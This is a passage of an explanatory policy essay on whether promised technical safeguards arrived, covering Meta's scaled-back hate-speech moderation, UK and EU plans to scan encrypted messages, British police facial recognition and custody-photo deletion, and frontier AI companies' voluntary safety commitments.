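Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in late 2021. On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that its filters would focus on illegal and "high-severity" violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation. Meta would act on other violations only after someone reported them. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes the announcement, which said Meta would also require "much higher confidence" before removing anything. For much hate speech, this was a return to the reactive system that Zuckerberg had told senators Facebook was leaving behind.

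Meta justified the change by pointing to its software's mistakes. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that scanning for all violations had resulted in "too much content being censored that shouldn't have been", according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. The complaint had substance, and EFF, an American civil liberties group, welcomed the admission that automated flagging caused errors. EFF also noted reports that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. But Meta also rewrote its rules to allow some posts attacking immigrants and LGBTQ people, which it did not need to do to fix the software's mistakes.

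In the first quarter of 2025 Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. That is about 15 per cent of the number in the third quarter of 2020. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States while prevalence stayed largely unchanged for most problems. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction in mistakes at more than 75 per cent.

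A company that removes far fewer posts will also wrongly remove fewer, so the drop in mistakes does not show that the software improved. The steady prevalence is more informative, because Meta measures it from a sample of views, whether or not its filters flagged the posts. But the new rules also changed how Meta assesses hate speech, as the digital rights group SMEX pointed out. Posts that Meta now permits no longer count towards prevalence.

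Outside studies found more abuse. In one, hateful comments aimed at American lawmakers rose from 6,900 before the change to more than 30,000 after it, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600. Politicians attract unusual hostility, and political events can increase it, so these numbers do not show how much abuse rose across the whole site.

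In early 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested the reporting system that Meta now relied on. Its researchers reported 253 accounts and posts on Meta's Instagram, and the company removed about 18 of them, or 7 per cent, according to Israel National News. The researchers chose the material themselves, and Meta may have judged that some of it broke no rule. Even so, 7 per cent is a poor result for a system that depends on users to report what its filters no longer scan for.

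### What language models can do in 2026

Older classifiers learned mostly from labelled examples of each kind of violation. A large language model can process a written policy and a post together, and often distinguish a slur from a quotation of one. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* lists more accurate interpretation of context as a possible benefit. The board, which reviews Meta's decisions, urged companies to extend the benefits beyond English, because software that handles a language poorly both misses violations and removes harmless posts.

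In 2025 Meta began using language models to remove posts from reviewers' queues when it was confident that they broke no rule. In the first half of 2026 the models helped reduce the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). That is a substantial improvement, but recognising nudity depends much less on context than recognising hate speech does.

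The same report puts precision at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve is a mistake. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta recalled its earlier finding that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of all content. That figure sounds far better because, as with the proactive rate, it uses a different total, counting mistakes as a share of all content rather than of enforcement actions. People had produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content that quarter, and 0.1 per cent of 200 billion is 200 million.

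For hateful conduct, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* lists prevalence, the amount of content acted on, the proactive rate, appeals and restored posts. It does not list recall, the measure that was so low in the internal estimates of 2021. Meta has also started using AI to help measure prevalence. If the model that labels the sample makes the same errors with a dialect as the model that enforces the rules, the prevalence estimate will leave out the same posts that enforcement missed.

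### Whether the forecast came true

Zuckerberg predicted tools that could deal with "some of the nuances" and flag posts more accurately. That modest forecast has very probably come true, well before April 2028. The language models of 2026 can interpret context that Facebook's software could not in 2018. How well they do this in Burmese or Bengali on Meta's own sites is unknown, because Meta publishes no recall figures by language.

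Zuckerberg forecast only what the tools would be able to do, but legislators could reasonably have expected Facebook to use them to find most hate speech before anyone complained. It has not done so. In 2021 the main obstacle was the software, which could not remove much more without making too many mistakes. Since January 2025 Meta's own choice has mattered more. A better classifier lets a company remove more hate speech for the same number of mistakes, or make fewer mistakes while removing just as much. Meta instead chose to make fewer mistakes by removing less, though it could reverse that choice before the ten years are up.

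## Laws that assume a safe way to scan encrypted messages

Facebook's software could examine the posts it judged, but the company that runs an encrypted service such as WhatsApp or Signal cannot read the messages it carries, so a filter on its servers cannot check them. Child abusers use such services to trade images. British ministers and the European Commission responded with laws that depended on finding those images without destroying everyone else's privacy. They promised this safeguard, but private companies would have to build it.

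### How a phone could check a picture

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's phone, using keys that only the phones in the conversation hold. The messaging company's servers pass on the scrambled version, and the recipient's phone unscrambles it.

Services without this encryption look for known abuse images by hash matching. When analysts confirm that an image is illegal, software reduces it to a short code, called a hash, which is added to a list. The service computes a hash for every picture users send and compares it with the list. Engineers design these hashes to change little when someone resizes a picture. Hash matching cannot find new images, because their hashes are not on the list. To find those, or to detect grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them, a service needs a classifier, the kind of software Facebook used to look for hate speech.

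Client-side scanning moves the check onto the user's own device:

1. The user chooses a picture to send.
2. Software on the phone computes its hash or runs a classifier on it.
3. If the picture matches the list or scores too high, the phone blocks it or reports it.
4. Otherwise, the phone encrypts the picture and sends it.

If the phone reports a picture, someone outside the conversation learns what was in the picture. Supporters can still say that scanning does not break the encryption, because the encryption itself still works.

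In 2021 Apple announced a similar system, which would check pictures on people's devices for child abuse, but it shelved the plan in 2022 after criticism (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). The system would have checked photos being uploaded to Apple's online storage, not messages. Apple later explained that scanning everyone's private photos would give data thieves new openings and could lead to wider surveillance. More engineering would not have removed these objections, because they apply to the idea itself.

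Apple offers another on-device tool, Communication Safety, which deals with children sending and receiving nude pictures. A reader quoted in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) pointed out that this is a different task from catching adults who share abuse images. A phone can evidently recognise some kinds of picture, and people disagree mainly about what it should do next and who should control the list.

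### Five prototypes in five months

In September 2021 Priti Patel, the British Home Secretary, launched the Safety Tech Challenge Fund. In *Government funds new tech in the fight against online child abuse*, the UK government promised £555,000 for five projects that would "scan, detect and flag" abuse images "without breaking end-to-end encryption". The teams had five months to build proofs of concept, according to *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention Detection Tools in E2EE Environments*, a set of slides by May-Chahal, De Cristofaro and colleagues. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material, and E2EE for end-to-end encryption.

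May-Chahal and De Cristofaro helped evaluate the prototypes for REPHRAIN, a publicly funded research consortium on online harms. The final report stated that there was "no published research on computational tools that can prevent CSAM in E2EE", according to the Bentham's Gaze blog post *A well-executed exercise in snake oil evaluation* (2023). The blogger had sat on the panel that awarded REPHRAIN its grant, and had thought the fund "intellectually dishonest" from the start.

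The post is insulting, but its main argument is sound. Software that recognises a picture works the same way whether or not the phone is about to encrypt it. A prototype could therefore recognise abuse images very well without showing whether people can keep private conversations once every phone runs it. According to DSIT's *Safety Tech Challenge Fund round 2 evaluation*, the fund's second round, which began in June 2023, addressed a different problem, people sharing links to abuse material.

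### The power in the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act of 2023 gave Ofcom, the British communications regulator, the power to issue Technology Notices. Under section 121, a notice about child abuse content can cover private messages as well as public posts. It can order a company to use "accredited technology", meaning a product that Ofcom or its appointee has certified as meeting minimum standards of accuracy. Or it can order the company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find technology that meets those standards.

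While the Online Safety Bill was in Parliament, WhatsApp, Signal and Threema asked for it to protect encryption, and warned that companies would have to leave the UK if the bill forced them to weaken encryption. The government added a requirement for Ofcom to commission a report from a "skilled person" before issuing a notice, according to Computer Weekly's *Government boosts protection for encryption in Online Safety Bill*.

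In the final hours of debate in the House of Lords in September 2023, the minister Lord Parkinson said that Ofcom could issue a notice only "where technically feasible" and where the technology had been accredited, according to Computing's *Government quietly U turns to avoid big tech showdown*. UKTN (2023) reported his statement as a concession that nobody could yet scan encrypted messages without undermining privacy.

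The promised safeguard is strongly linked to the law. The government that drafted the legal power had paid for the safeguard's prototypes, and its minister cited the future tool to reassure the chamber about to pass the bill.

His assurance went further than the procedure that followed. According to its annual report on these powers (Ofcom, 2026), Ofcom must obtain the skilled person's report, warn the company, hear its reply, and satisfy itself that a notice is necessary and proportionate. Ofcom's report does not list technical feasibility as a separate condition, and only a notice to use a specific product requires the product to be accredited. Ofcom must also weigh the effects on free expression and privacy law before issuing that kind of notice, but its report does not list the same duty for a "best endeavours" notice. Shurson, Keenan and O Floinn objected to this difference in their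 response to Ofcom's consultation, because both kinds of notice carry similar risks to people's rights.

### What the accuracy standards measure

Ofcom consulted on the standards from December 2024 to March 2025. It received more than 800 responses, 782 of them through an Open Rights Group campaign supporting encryption. At the end of 2025 it still described this part of the law as "not active". It sent its advice to the UK government in May 2026, and ministers published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.

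Under the draft in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), an assessor gives each of a developer's answers five points if the evidence is robust, one if it has notable limitations and none if it is missing or misleading. A product needs 80 per cent of the available points for its performance metrics, at least 40 per cent for every other objective, and 60 per cent overall. Developers must measure the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the product wrongly flags, but the draft sets no maximum for it.

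MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reported that Ofcom also decided against making independent tests compulsory. These would have been expensive and legally awkward, since the testers would need a collection of illegal images. In Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), the consultancy PUBLIC estimated the first-year cost at £1.2 million to £9.3 million with independent tests, and £233,000 to £1.8 million without them.

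The standards do not cover safety, the harder part of the promise. In its replies to the consultation, Ofcom explained that the standards measure accuracy "in the abstract" and not in a particular setting such as an encrypted service. A product could therefore be accredited before anyone had shown that it was safe to put on a billion phones. Ofcom says it cannot judge the effect on privacy until it knows which company would use the product, and that it will assess this before issuing a notice. It also acknowledged that "suitable technology may not currently exist", but said it did not need to reach a view on this yet.

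PUBLIC estimated that Ofcom would need 6 to 14 months to set up an accreditation scheme and 4 to 9 months to assess a product. If that work started in September 2026, the first product would be accredited between July 2027 and August 2028.

On 16 November 2026 Ofcom left client-side scanning out of its new child safety rules, saying it had no power under the Act "to regulate devices". Martin reports that Ofcom did not rule out the method under section 121 and had not announced any accredited product. The new rules, which Parliament has yet to approve, provide an interim safeguard. Large platforms would have to search public posts for abuse images, including new ones. On encrypted services, a company could judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that the police have identified.

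### How many harmless pictures a scanner would flag

Abuse images are a tiny share of what people send, so a scanner has the same problem with false alarms as Facebook's hate speech filters. On a hypothetical service where people send 1 billion pictures a day and one in a million is illegal, a scanner that catches 90 per cent of the illegal pictures would find 900 of the 1,000 sent each day.

If p is the illegal share, r the share of illegal pictures that the scanner catches and f the false positive rate, then:

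share of flags that are correct = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

| False positive rate | Harmless pictures flagged each day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 90% |

A scanner that was right about 999 of every 1,000 harmless pictures would still flag a million of them a day. If each took ten seconds to check, the company would need about 350 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. They would spend nearly all that time looking at innocent people's private pictures.

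False positives are a much bigger problem for classifiers than for hash matching, which usually makes far fewer mistakes. A company can also reduce them by waiting for several matches before it flags an account. This works well if the errors are independent, but a parent who sends 20 similar beach photos might trigger the same error 20 times. Waiting for several matches also misses an abuser who sends a single picture.

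### Europe takes encrypted messages out

The European Commission's 2022 proposal, which critics call Chat Control, would have let authorities order a service to search messages, including encrypted ones, for abuse material. The European Parliament's 2023 position allowed such orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judge's approval. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages. Opponents quoted by Tsai said the Council's text still pressured companies to scan "voluntarily".

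By June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude all encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). The Parliament had made this a condition for discussing detection, and France described it as a concession by the member states.

EU governments and the Parliament still disagree about messages that companies can read. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, described the choice as either letting services voluntarily scan all their users or requiring them to scan suspects. Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that talks in late September ended without agreement on private chats. According to a German diplomatic cable from November, at least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants searches only for known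 images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. The next round of talks is due on 8 December.

The regulation was supposed to replace temporary rules from 2021 that let companies scan unencrypted messages. Because there was still no permanent law, the EU extended them in July 2026 (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). The new version expires on 3 April 2028 and expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted messages.

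European legislators removed the part of the proposal that most depended on a safe way to scan encrypted messages, which nobody had. This was a setback for children's groups, because the EU now has no prospect of detecting abuse images in encrypted chats under this law.

### Whether more effort would produce the tool

Child-protection bodies argue that legal powers can lead to better tools. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which works to remove abuse images from the internet, asked Ofcom to turn accreditation into a respected public mark that would encourage developers to innovate. Another respondent suggested an early stage of accreditation to help new products attract investment.

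This argument makes sense because a messaging company has little commercial reason to build a scanner that many of its customers would hate, so the market may never supply one unless the law creates a demand. The tankers in Alaska went without double bottoms partly because oil could be shipped without them. The IWF also maintains that the technology for matching known images is already effective and protects privacy, and it argues in *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* (2025) for stopping such images before they enter an encrypted service.

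Cryptographers reply that more effort would not remove the obstacle. A group of them argued in a 2021 paper that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. FIPR (2026), a British internet policy group, told Ofcom that communications technology cannot be both secure on a global network and open to large-scale inspection. Software that searches for abuse images could be made to search for political leaflets by changing its list of targets. Ordinary users could not check the list, because it consists of codes for pictures they may not lawfully possess.

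The two sides are partly arguing about different promises. One is that nobody outside a conversation can learn anything about its contents, which a tool that reports illegal pictures violates by definition. The other is that innocent people's pictures will almost never reach a stranger, and better engineering can help a great deal with that. The British government promised detection "without breaking end-to-end encryption", which sounds like the first promise, but a tool that reports what it finds can offer only the second. The specification for a bomblet that fails less than 1 per cent of the time is hard to meet, but it does not contain a contradiction like this.

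### An unused power

There is a good case for passing the power before a safe tool exists. Legislation is slow, and Ofcom's standards alone took nearly three years after the Act. If a safe tool does appear, children will not have to wait for another bill. The Act also requires a product to be accredited before anyone can be ordered to scan with it. Arizona's rules gave the public no such protection from Uber's cars, which were on the road before their software was ready.

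Parliament gave the state the power to order companies to search private messages before anyone could know how often the search would go wrong or who would control it. A minister now approves the standards, and the regulator, Ofcom, decides whether to use the power. Index on Censorship's *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025) argues that a notice ordering such a search would end access to end-to-end encrypted messaging in Britain and breach human rights law. Ofcom would have to consider those objections before issuing a notice, but Parliament would not have to vote on them again.

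The drafting is therefore prudent about accuracy, but it creates the scanning power before anyone has shown that privacy can be protected. The "best endeavours" route weakens even the accuracy safeguard, because Ofcom could order a company to start work on a scanner before any accredited product exists. Parliament could have kept the decision for itself by requiring a new vote once a named product had passed tests on an encrypted service. The EU's temporary rules come closer to this, since they expire in April 2028 and legislators will have to look at the evidence again if they want scanning to continue.

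## Police facial recognition, photo deletion and human checking

British police photograph the people they arrest, and since 2013 they have been able to search those photographs nationally with facial recognition software. Officials have offered innocent people two safeguards: future computer systems would make it easier to delete photographs of people never convicted, and a trained person would check every suggested match. American police also rely on human checking, which failed in Detroit.

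### A ruling that allowed "months, not years"

In June 2012 the High Court (2012) in London ruled on the Metropolitan Police's retention of photographs of two people who had been arrested but not charged. One was a woman stopped for cycling on a pavement and then arrested for assault. The other was a boy suspected of rape. The force's policy was to keep such photographs for at least six years. It would not review hers for ten years and could keep his until he was 100. The court found that this breached the right to private life, partly because the policy did not adequately distinguish convicted people from everyone else.

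The judges declared the policy unlawful but did not order the police to destroy the pictures. They gave the force a reasonable time to revise the policy, "to be measured in months, not years". A police commander had told them that a new policy was likely soon, and the judgment refers to the force's intention to write one. The promise is therefore strongly linked to the court's decision not to order the photographs destroyed.

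The government responded 56 months later with the Home Office's *Review of the Use and Retention of Custody Images* (2017). In the meantime the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, had added facial recognition to the Police National Database, which pools records from forces across the country. By July 2016 the database held more than 19 million custody photographs, many of them repeat pictures of the same people, and police could search more than 16 million by face.

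Under the review's scheme, people without a conviction could ask the police to delete their photograph, and the police should normally agree. If they didn't ask, the police would review the photograph after six or ten years, depending on the alleged offence, and should normally delete it then. This period could restart if the person came under suspicion again in the meantime.

By October 2017, 37 forces had received 67 deletion requests between them, according to a 2018 report by a committee of the UK Parliament. That is about one request for every 280,000 photographs on the database. The forces had decided 48 of the requests, refusing 14. The scheme was only eight months old, and many of the photographs showed convicted people, who had to wait years before applying, but 67 is still very few. The committee pointed out that people may not know they can apply.

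### Waiting for a computer that could delete

Police computers already deleted DNA and fingerprint records automatically. The Home Office (2019) explained in a May paper that the Police National Computer used two reference numbers, one for the arrest and one for the person, to follow a case to its outcome and manage the deletion. Each force kept custody photographs on its own separate systems, and these systems generally had no connection to the courts or prosecutors. A Home Office official told the committee that there was "no mechanism at the moment" to link a photograph to the fact that its subject had not been convicted.

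The 2017 review rejected automatic deletion because staff would have to examine every existing record by hand. It expected new technology to link the data and improve decisions about deletion. The Home Office later told the committee that its planned National Law Enforcement Data Programme would allow "a considerably more flexible approach to automatic deletion". It cited this future system while declining to order manual deletion, which strongly links the promise to the decision, although the cost might have led it to the same decision anyway.

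The staff time needed to review photographs by hand was a real obstacle, but mainly for the backlog. At five minutes per record, checking 19 million photographs would take nearly 1.6 million hours, or about 1,000 people working for a year. Police know when they drop a case, so they could probably have deleted new photographs by hand at that point. Seven forces also used a system called Athena that could delete photographs after a set time if a force switched the function on.

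The review also argued that photographs are less intrusive than DNA because most people show their faces in public every day. But a custody photograph also reveals that the police once arrested the person. Paul Wiles, then the Biometrics Commissioner, added that a national database and powerful search software had turned facial images "into something new".

The committee called the government's approach "unacceptable". It wanted photographs of people never convicted to be deleted automatically or, if the new computers were late, through a comprehensive manual process. BFEG (2017), the government's advisory group on the ethics of biometrics, had already recommended that future systems delete photographs automatically. BFEG also wanted ministers to agree the rules on retention before anyone developed the technology.

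The promise of automatic deletion still had no firm date and no penalty for missing one. In another paper in September 2019, the Home Office (2019) announced a second review of custody images and said the pictures would "ultimately" go to a new Law Enforcement Data Service. In December 2025 police were still searching about 19 million photographs on the old database. In the 2023–24 report, quoted by Computer Weekly, the biometrics commissioner found that forces "continue to retain and use images" of people who had not been charged.

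Meanwhile, retrospective searches, which compare a picture from a past incident with stored photographs, have become routine. Police ran 252,798 of them in 2024, or about 21,000 a month, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. By late 2025, the Home Office put the figure for the national database alone at more than 25,000 a month.

The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) acknowledged that facial images have no specific statutory oversight and that police have more discretion over them than over DNA and fingerprints. It said a new law must set out when police can keep such images. In November 2026 the government announced its plans in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), including compulsory independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could ask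 a court to stop a force from using the technology. The announcement does not mention deleting photographs of people never convicted.

William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked which safeguards the law itself would contain and whether the watchdog would have enough money and staff. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) shows that the government had not yet put the necessary Police Reform Bill before Parliament. More than fourteen years after the ruling, police still do not automatically delete the photos of everyone without a conviction. People can apply for deletion, and Lancashire Police's *Custody image deletion guidance* promises applicants a written decision and normally reasons for any refusal.

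### How a search produces a suspect

Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a set of numbers and compares it with the numbers for every photograph in a database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software returns a list of candidates with the highest scores first. Police can set a threshold for the score. As with Facebook's filters, a higher threshold puts fewer innocent people on the list but may also leave out the culprit.

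A high score means the software rates two pictures as similar. It does not give the probability that they show the same person, which also depends on whether the culprit is in the database. If he is not, every candidate on the list is wrong. Police policies therefore treat a match as a lead, which officers have to support with other evidence before they arrest anyone.

The size of the database matters as well. If f is the chance that the software wrongly matches a face with any one photograph, and N is the number of photographs, the chance of at least one wrong match is roughly:

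1 − (1 − f)^N

With 19 million photographs and an f of one in a billion, that chance is about 1.9 per cent. Deleting a quarter of the photographs would reduce it to about 1.4 per cent. The formula treats errors as independent, which they are not for relatives or repeat pictures of one person. But it shows that deletion leaves fewer mistakes for human checkers to catch, because someone whose photograph the police have deleted cannot appear on the list.

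A false match can be hard to spot. A witness who picks out a stranger by chance may choose someone who looks only vaguely like the culprit, but the software searches millions of faces for the closest resemblance. The reviewer therefore sees the innocent people who are easiest to confuse with the culprit. Like the operator in a self-driving car, the reviewer is also checking a machine that may usually seem to be right.

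### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In October 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a nearby suburb. They sent the match to Detroit's police with a written warning that it was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.

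Detroit police put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

Several people had the chance to catch the error, but the contractor who picked out Williams's picture had seen only the video. The software had supplied that picture because it resembled a still from the same video. Her choice looked like separate evidence, but it gave the police little more than a second opinion on the resemblance. They had technically followed the rule that a match needs support, but that support was not independent of the match.

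In a similar case in February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The software had matched her with a police photograph from an arrest years earlier, and the victim then chose her picture from a line-up. Prosecutors dropped that case too. In both cases, people checked the software's match but did not catch the error.

Williams sued, represented by lawyers including some from the American Civil Liberties Union. In June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and agreed to new rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition result. They also may not follow a result with a photo line-up unless they have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers on the technology's higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit cases since 2017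 in which police had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The rule on line-ups deals directly with what went wrong for Williams and Woodruff. A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years, so the new safeguard is much closer to an engineering commitment than the warning on the original document was. But the rule binds only Detroit, and it still depends on officers recognising which evidence is independent.

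### Error rates by ethnicity in the British tests

Researchers had known for years that many facial recognition algorithms make more mistakes with some groups than with others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms from 99 companies. In searches of a whole database, African American women were more likely than other groups to get a false match, according to ID Tech (2023).

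The National Physical Laboratory (2025), a British measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that police use to search the national database. When the right person was in the test database, the software found them in more than 99 per cent of searches. The laboratory also measured the false positive rate, which is how often a search for someone not in the database returned a wrong person. DIGIT reported large differences in this rate.

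| Person in the picture | False positive rate | Searches returning a wrong person, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |

The rate for Black people was almost 140 times the rate for white people. Human checking can reduce the number of mistakes without reducing that ratio. If reviewers rejected 95 per cent of wrong candidates from every group, about 28 in 10,000 searches for Black people would still produce a wrong suspect, compared with 0.2 in 10,000 for white people. To remove the disparity, reviewers would have to be much better at spotting errors involving Black people than errors involving white people.

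Bias also depends on the threshold. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use for live facial recognition. Cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the settings the police used. At lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, false matches increased and a significant racial imbalance appeared, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The laboratory's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* found no significant differences at the two higher of three thresholds for that system.

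A finding that software is fair therefore applies only to the settings tested, and whoever controls the threshold can undo the safeguard without changing the software.

### The threshold goes up and comes down again

Police leaders learned of the bias in the national database's software in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces across the country, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

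Ministers also learned of the bias that October, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the Home Office did not publish the results until December 2025. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had heard about them only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing", given that her office regularly dealt with the Home Office and police.

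The forces had a reasonable argument, because some of the lost leads were probably correct and leads are already scarce. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025) reported that 98 per cent of Police Scotland's searches of the same database produced no potential lead. The laboratory success rate is much higher, at 99 per cent, but it applies only when the right person is in the database. To keep the extra leads, however, the police accepted a known bias and relied on human reviewers to contain it.

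The Home Office defended this in its *Summary* (2025), which accompanied the test results. A trained operator looks at every candidate and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who must find other evidence before acting. The department wrote that these checks had "always been in place" and that the police were confident the checks protected the public. It reissued the training and guidance and asked the police inspectorate to assess how well the checks worked and whether the bias had affected anyone. Ministers were relying on the safeguard before inspectors had tested it. Human checking of these searches is best described as partial, because reviewers were in place but their effect on the bias was unproven.

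The Home Office planned a new algorithm as the lasting fix. According to its *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the laboratory had already found settings at which the algorithm showed no significant bias, and operational testing was due in early 2026. In November 2026 the Home Office said that forces could start using it "from next year". Updating the existing software might have helped sooner. The database ran version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

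### Arrests and solved crimes

Police defend facial recognition by citing its results. Live facial recognition in London led to more than 1,300 arrests between January 2024 and September 2025, for offences including rape, domestic abuse and robbery. One alert led officers to a convicted sex offender who was walking with a six-year-old girl, in breach of a court order.

Retrospective searches helped police identify 127 suspects after the riots of August 2024. South Wales Police used one to find Craig Walters, who had followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Officers arrested him within 48 hours, and a court jailed him for life. Another search identified a man who admitted burgling 79 properties. These cases show that the searches can solve serious crimes, but they don't show how many crimes the searches solve or how often they lead police to the wrong person.

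Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the previous year. The Home Office gave no figure for similar areas without cameras, so it is unclear how much of the fall the cameras caused.

Results from live use also give some idea of how well human checking works. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police's cameras produced 2,077 alerts, ten of them false, and led to 962 arrests. Officers rejected four of the ten false alerts before approaching anyone, according to the AI Incident Database. Eight of the ten involved people from Black or other ethnic minority backgrounds. If half the people passing the cameras belonged to those groups, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve them by chance about one time in 18, so ten errors are too few to show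 whether the live system is biased.

An officer who stops someone after a live alert can look at the person and ask for identification. A reviewer checking a retrospective match from a blurred image can only compare it with another photograph, as police in Detroit did. The low error rate of live alerts is therefore weak evidence that retrospective searches are equally safe.

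## Safety commitments by frontier AI companies

British police used facial recognition for years before ministers planned a law about it. Governments have also been slow to legislate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and began by asking the companies for promises. The companies promised to build or publish certain things, such as safety reports, and to refrain from others, such as releasing a model before its safeguards worked.

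Promises to build safeguards usually fail through neglect, when nobody assigns enough money or staff to meet the deadline. A promise to hold back a model under certain conditions can be easy to keep for years, because it requires no action until the company has a model it ought to hold back. The company then has to judge whether its own condition for stopping applies, while it has a product waiting for release and competitors close behind.

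### Pledges in Washington and Seoul

At a White House meeting in July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments. They promised to publish a report on each major new public model more powerful than existing ones, covering their safety tests, the model's limitations and its effects on risks such as bias. That October, Google and other companies made a similar commitment in a G7 code of conduct, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

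In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks describing how they would test their models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and deal with any they found. Four more joined later. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

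These frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher of the Midas Project, a group that tracks breaches of such commitments, accepts that there was a reasonable case for letting the companies lead. The case was that the companies understood their systems best, conventional regulation could not keep pace, and legislators had to work with the industry's approach to pass anything. The frameworks are strongly linked to the legislators' decision to let companies write most of their own safety rules, because the laws require each company to have a framework.

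The link between the companies' safety commitments and the absence of a federal law is weaker. In March 2026 the Trump administration recommended overriding state AI laws and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks. On 29 September executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed another voluntary accord at the White House, according to Brinsa's *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026). The accord may have made it easier to do without a law, but the administration already had other reasons for not wanting one. Vice President JD Vance had said in 2025 that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety.

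### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In mid-2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised that over the next four years the team would get 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured.

In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI dissolved the team and folded it into its other research, Goldman (2024) reported. Unnamed sources in Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) said the team never received the promised computing power. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. According to a summary by Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share of computing power at 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

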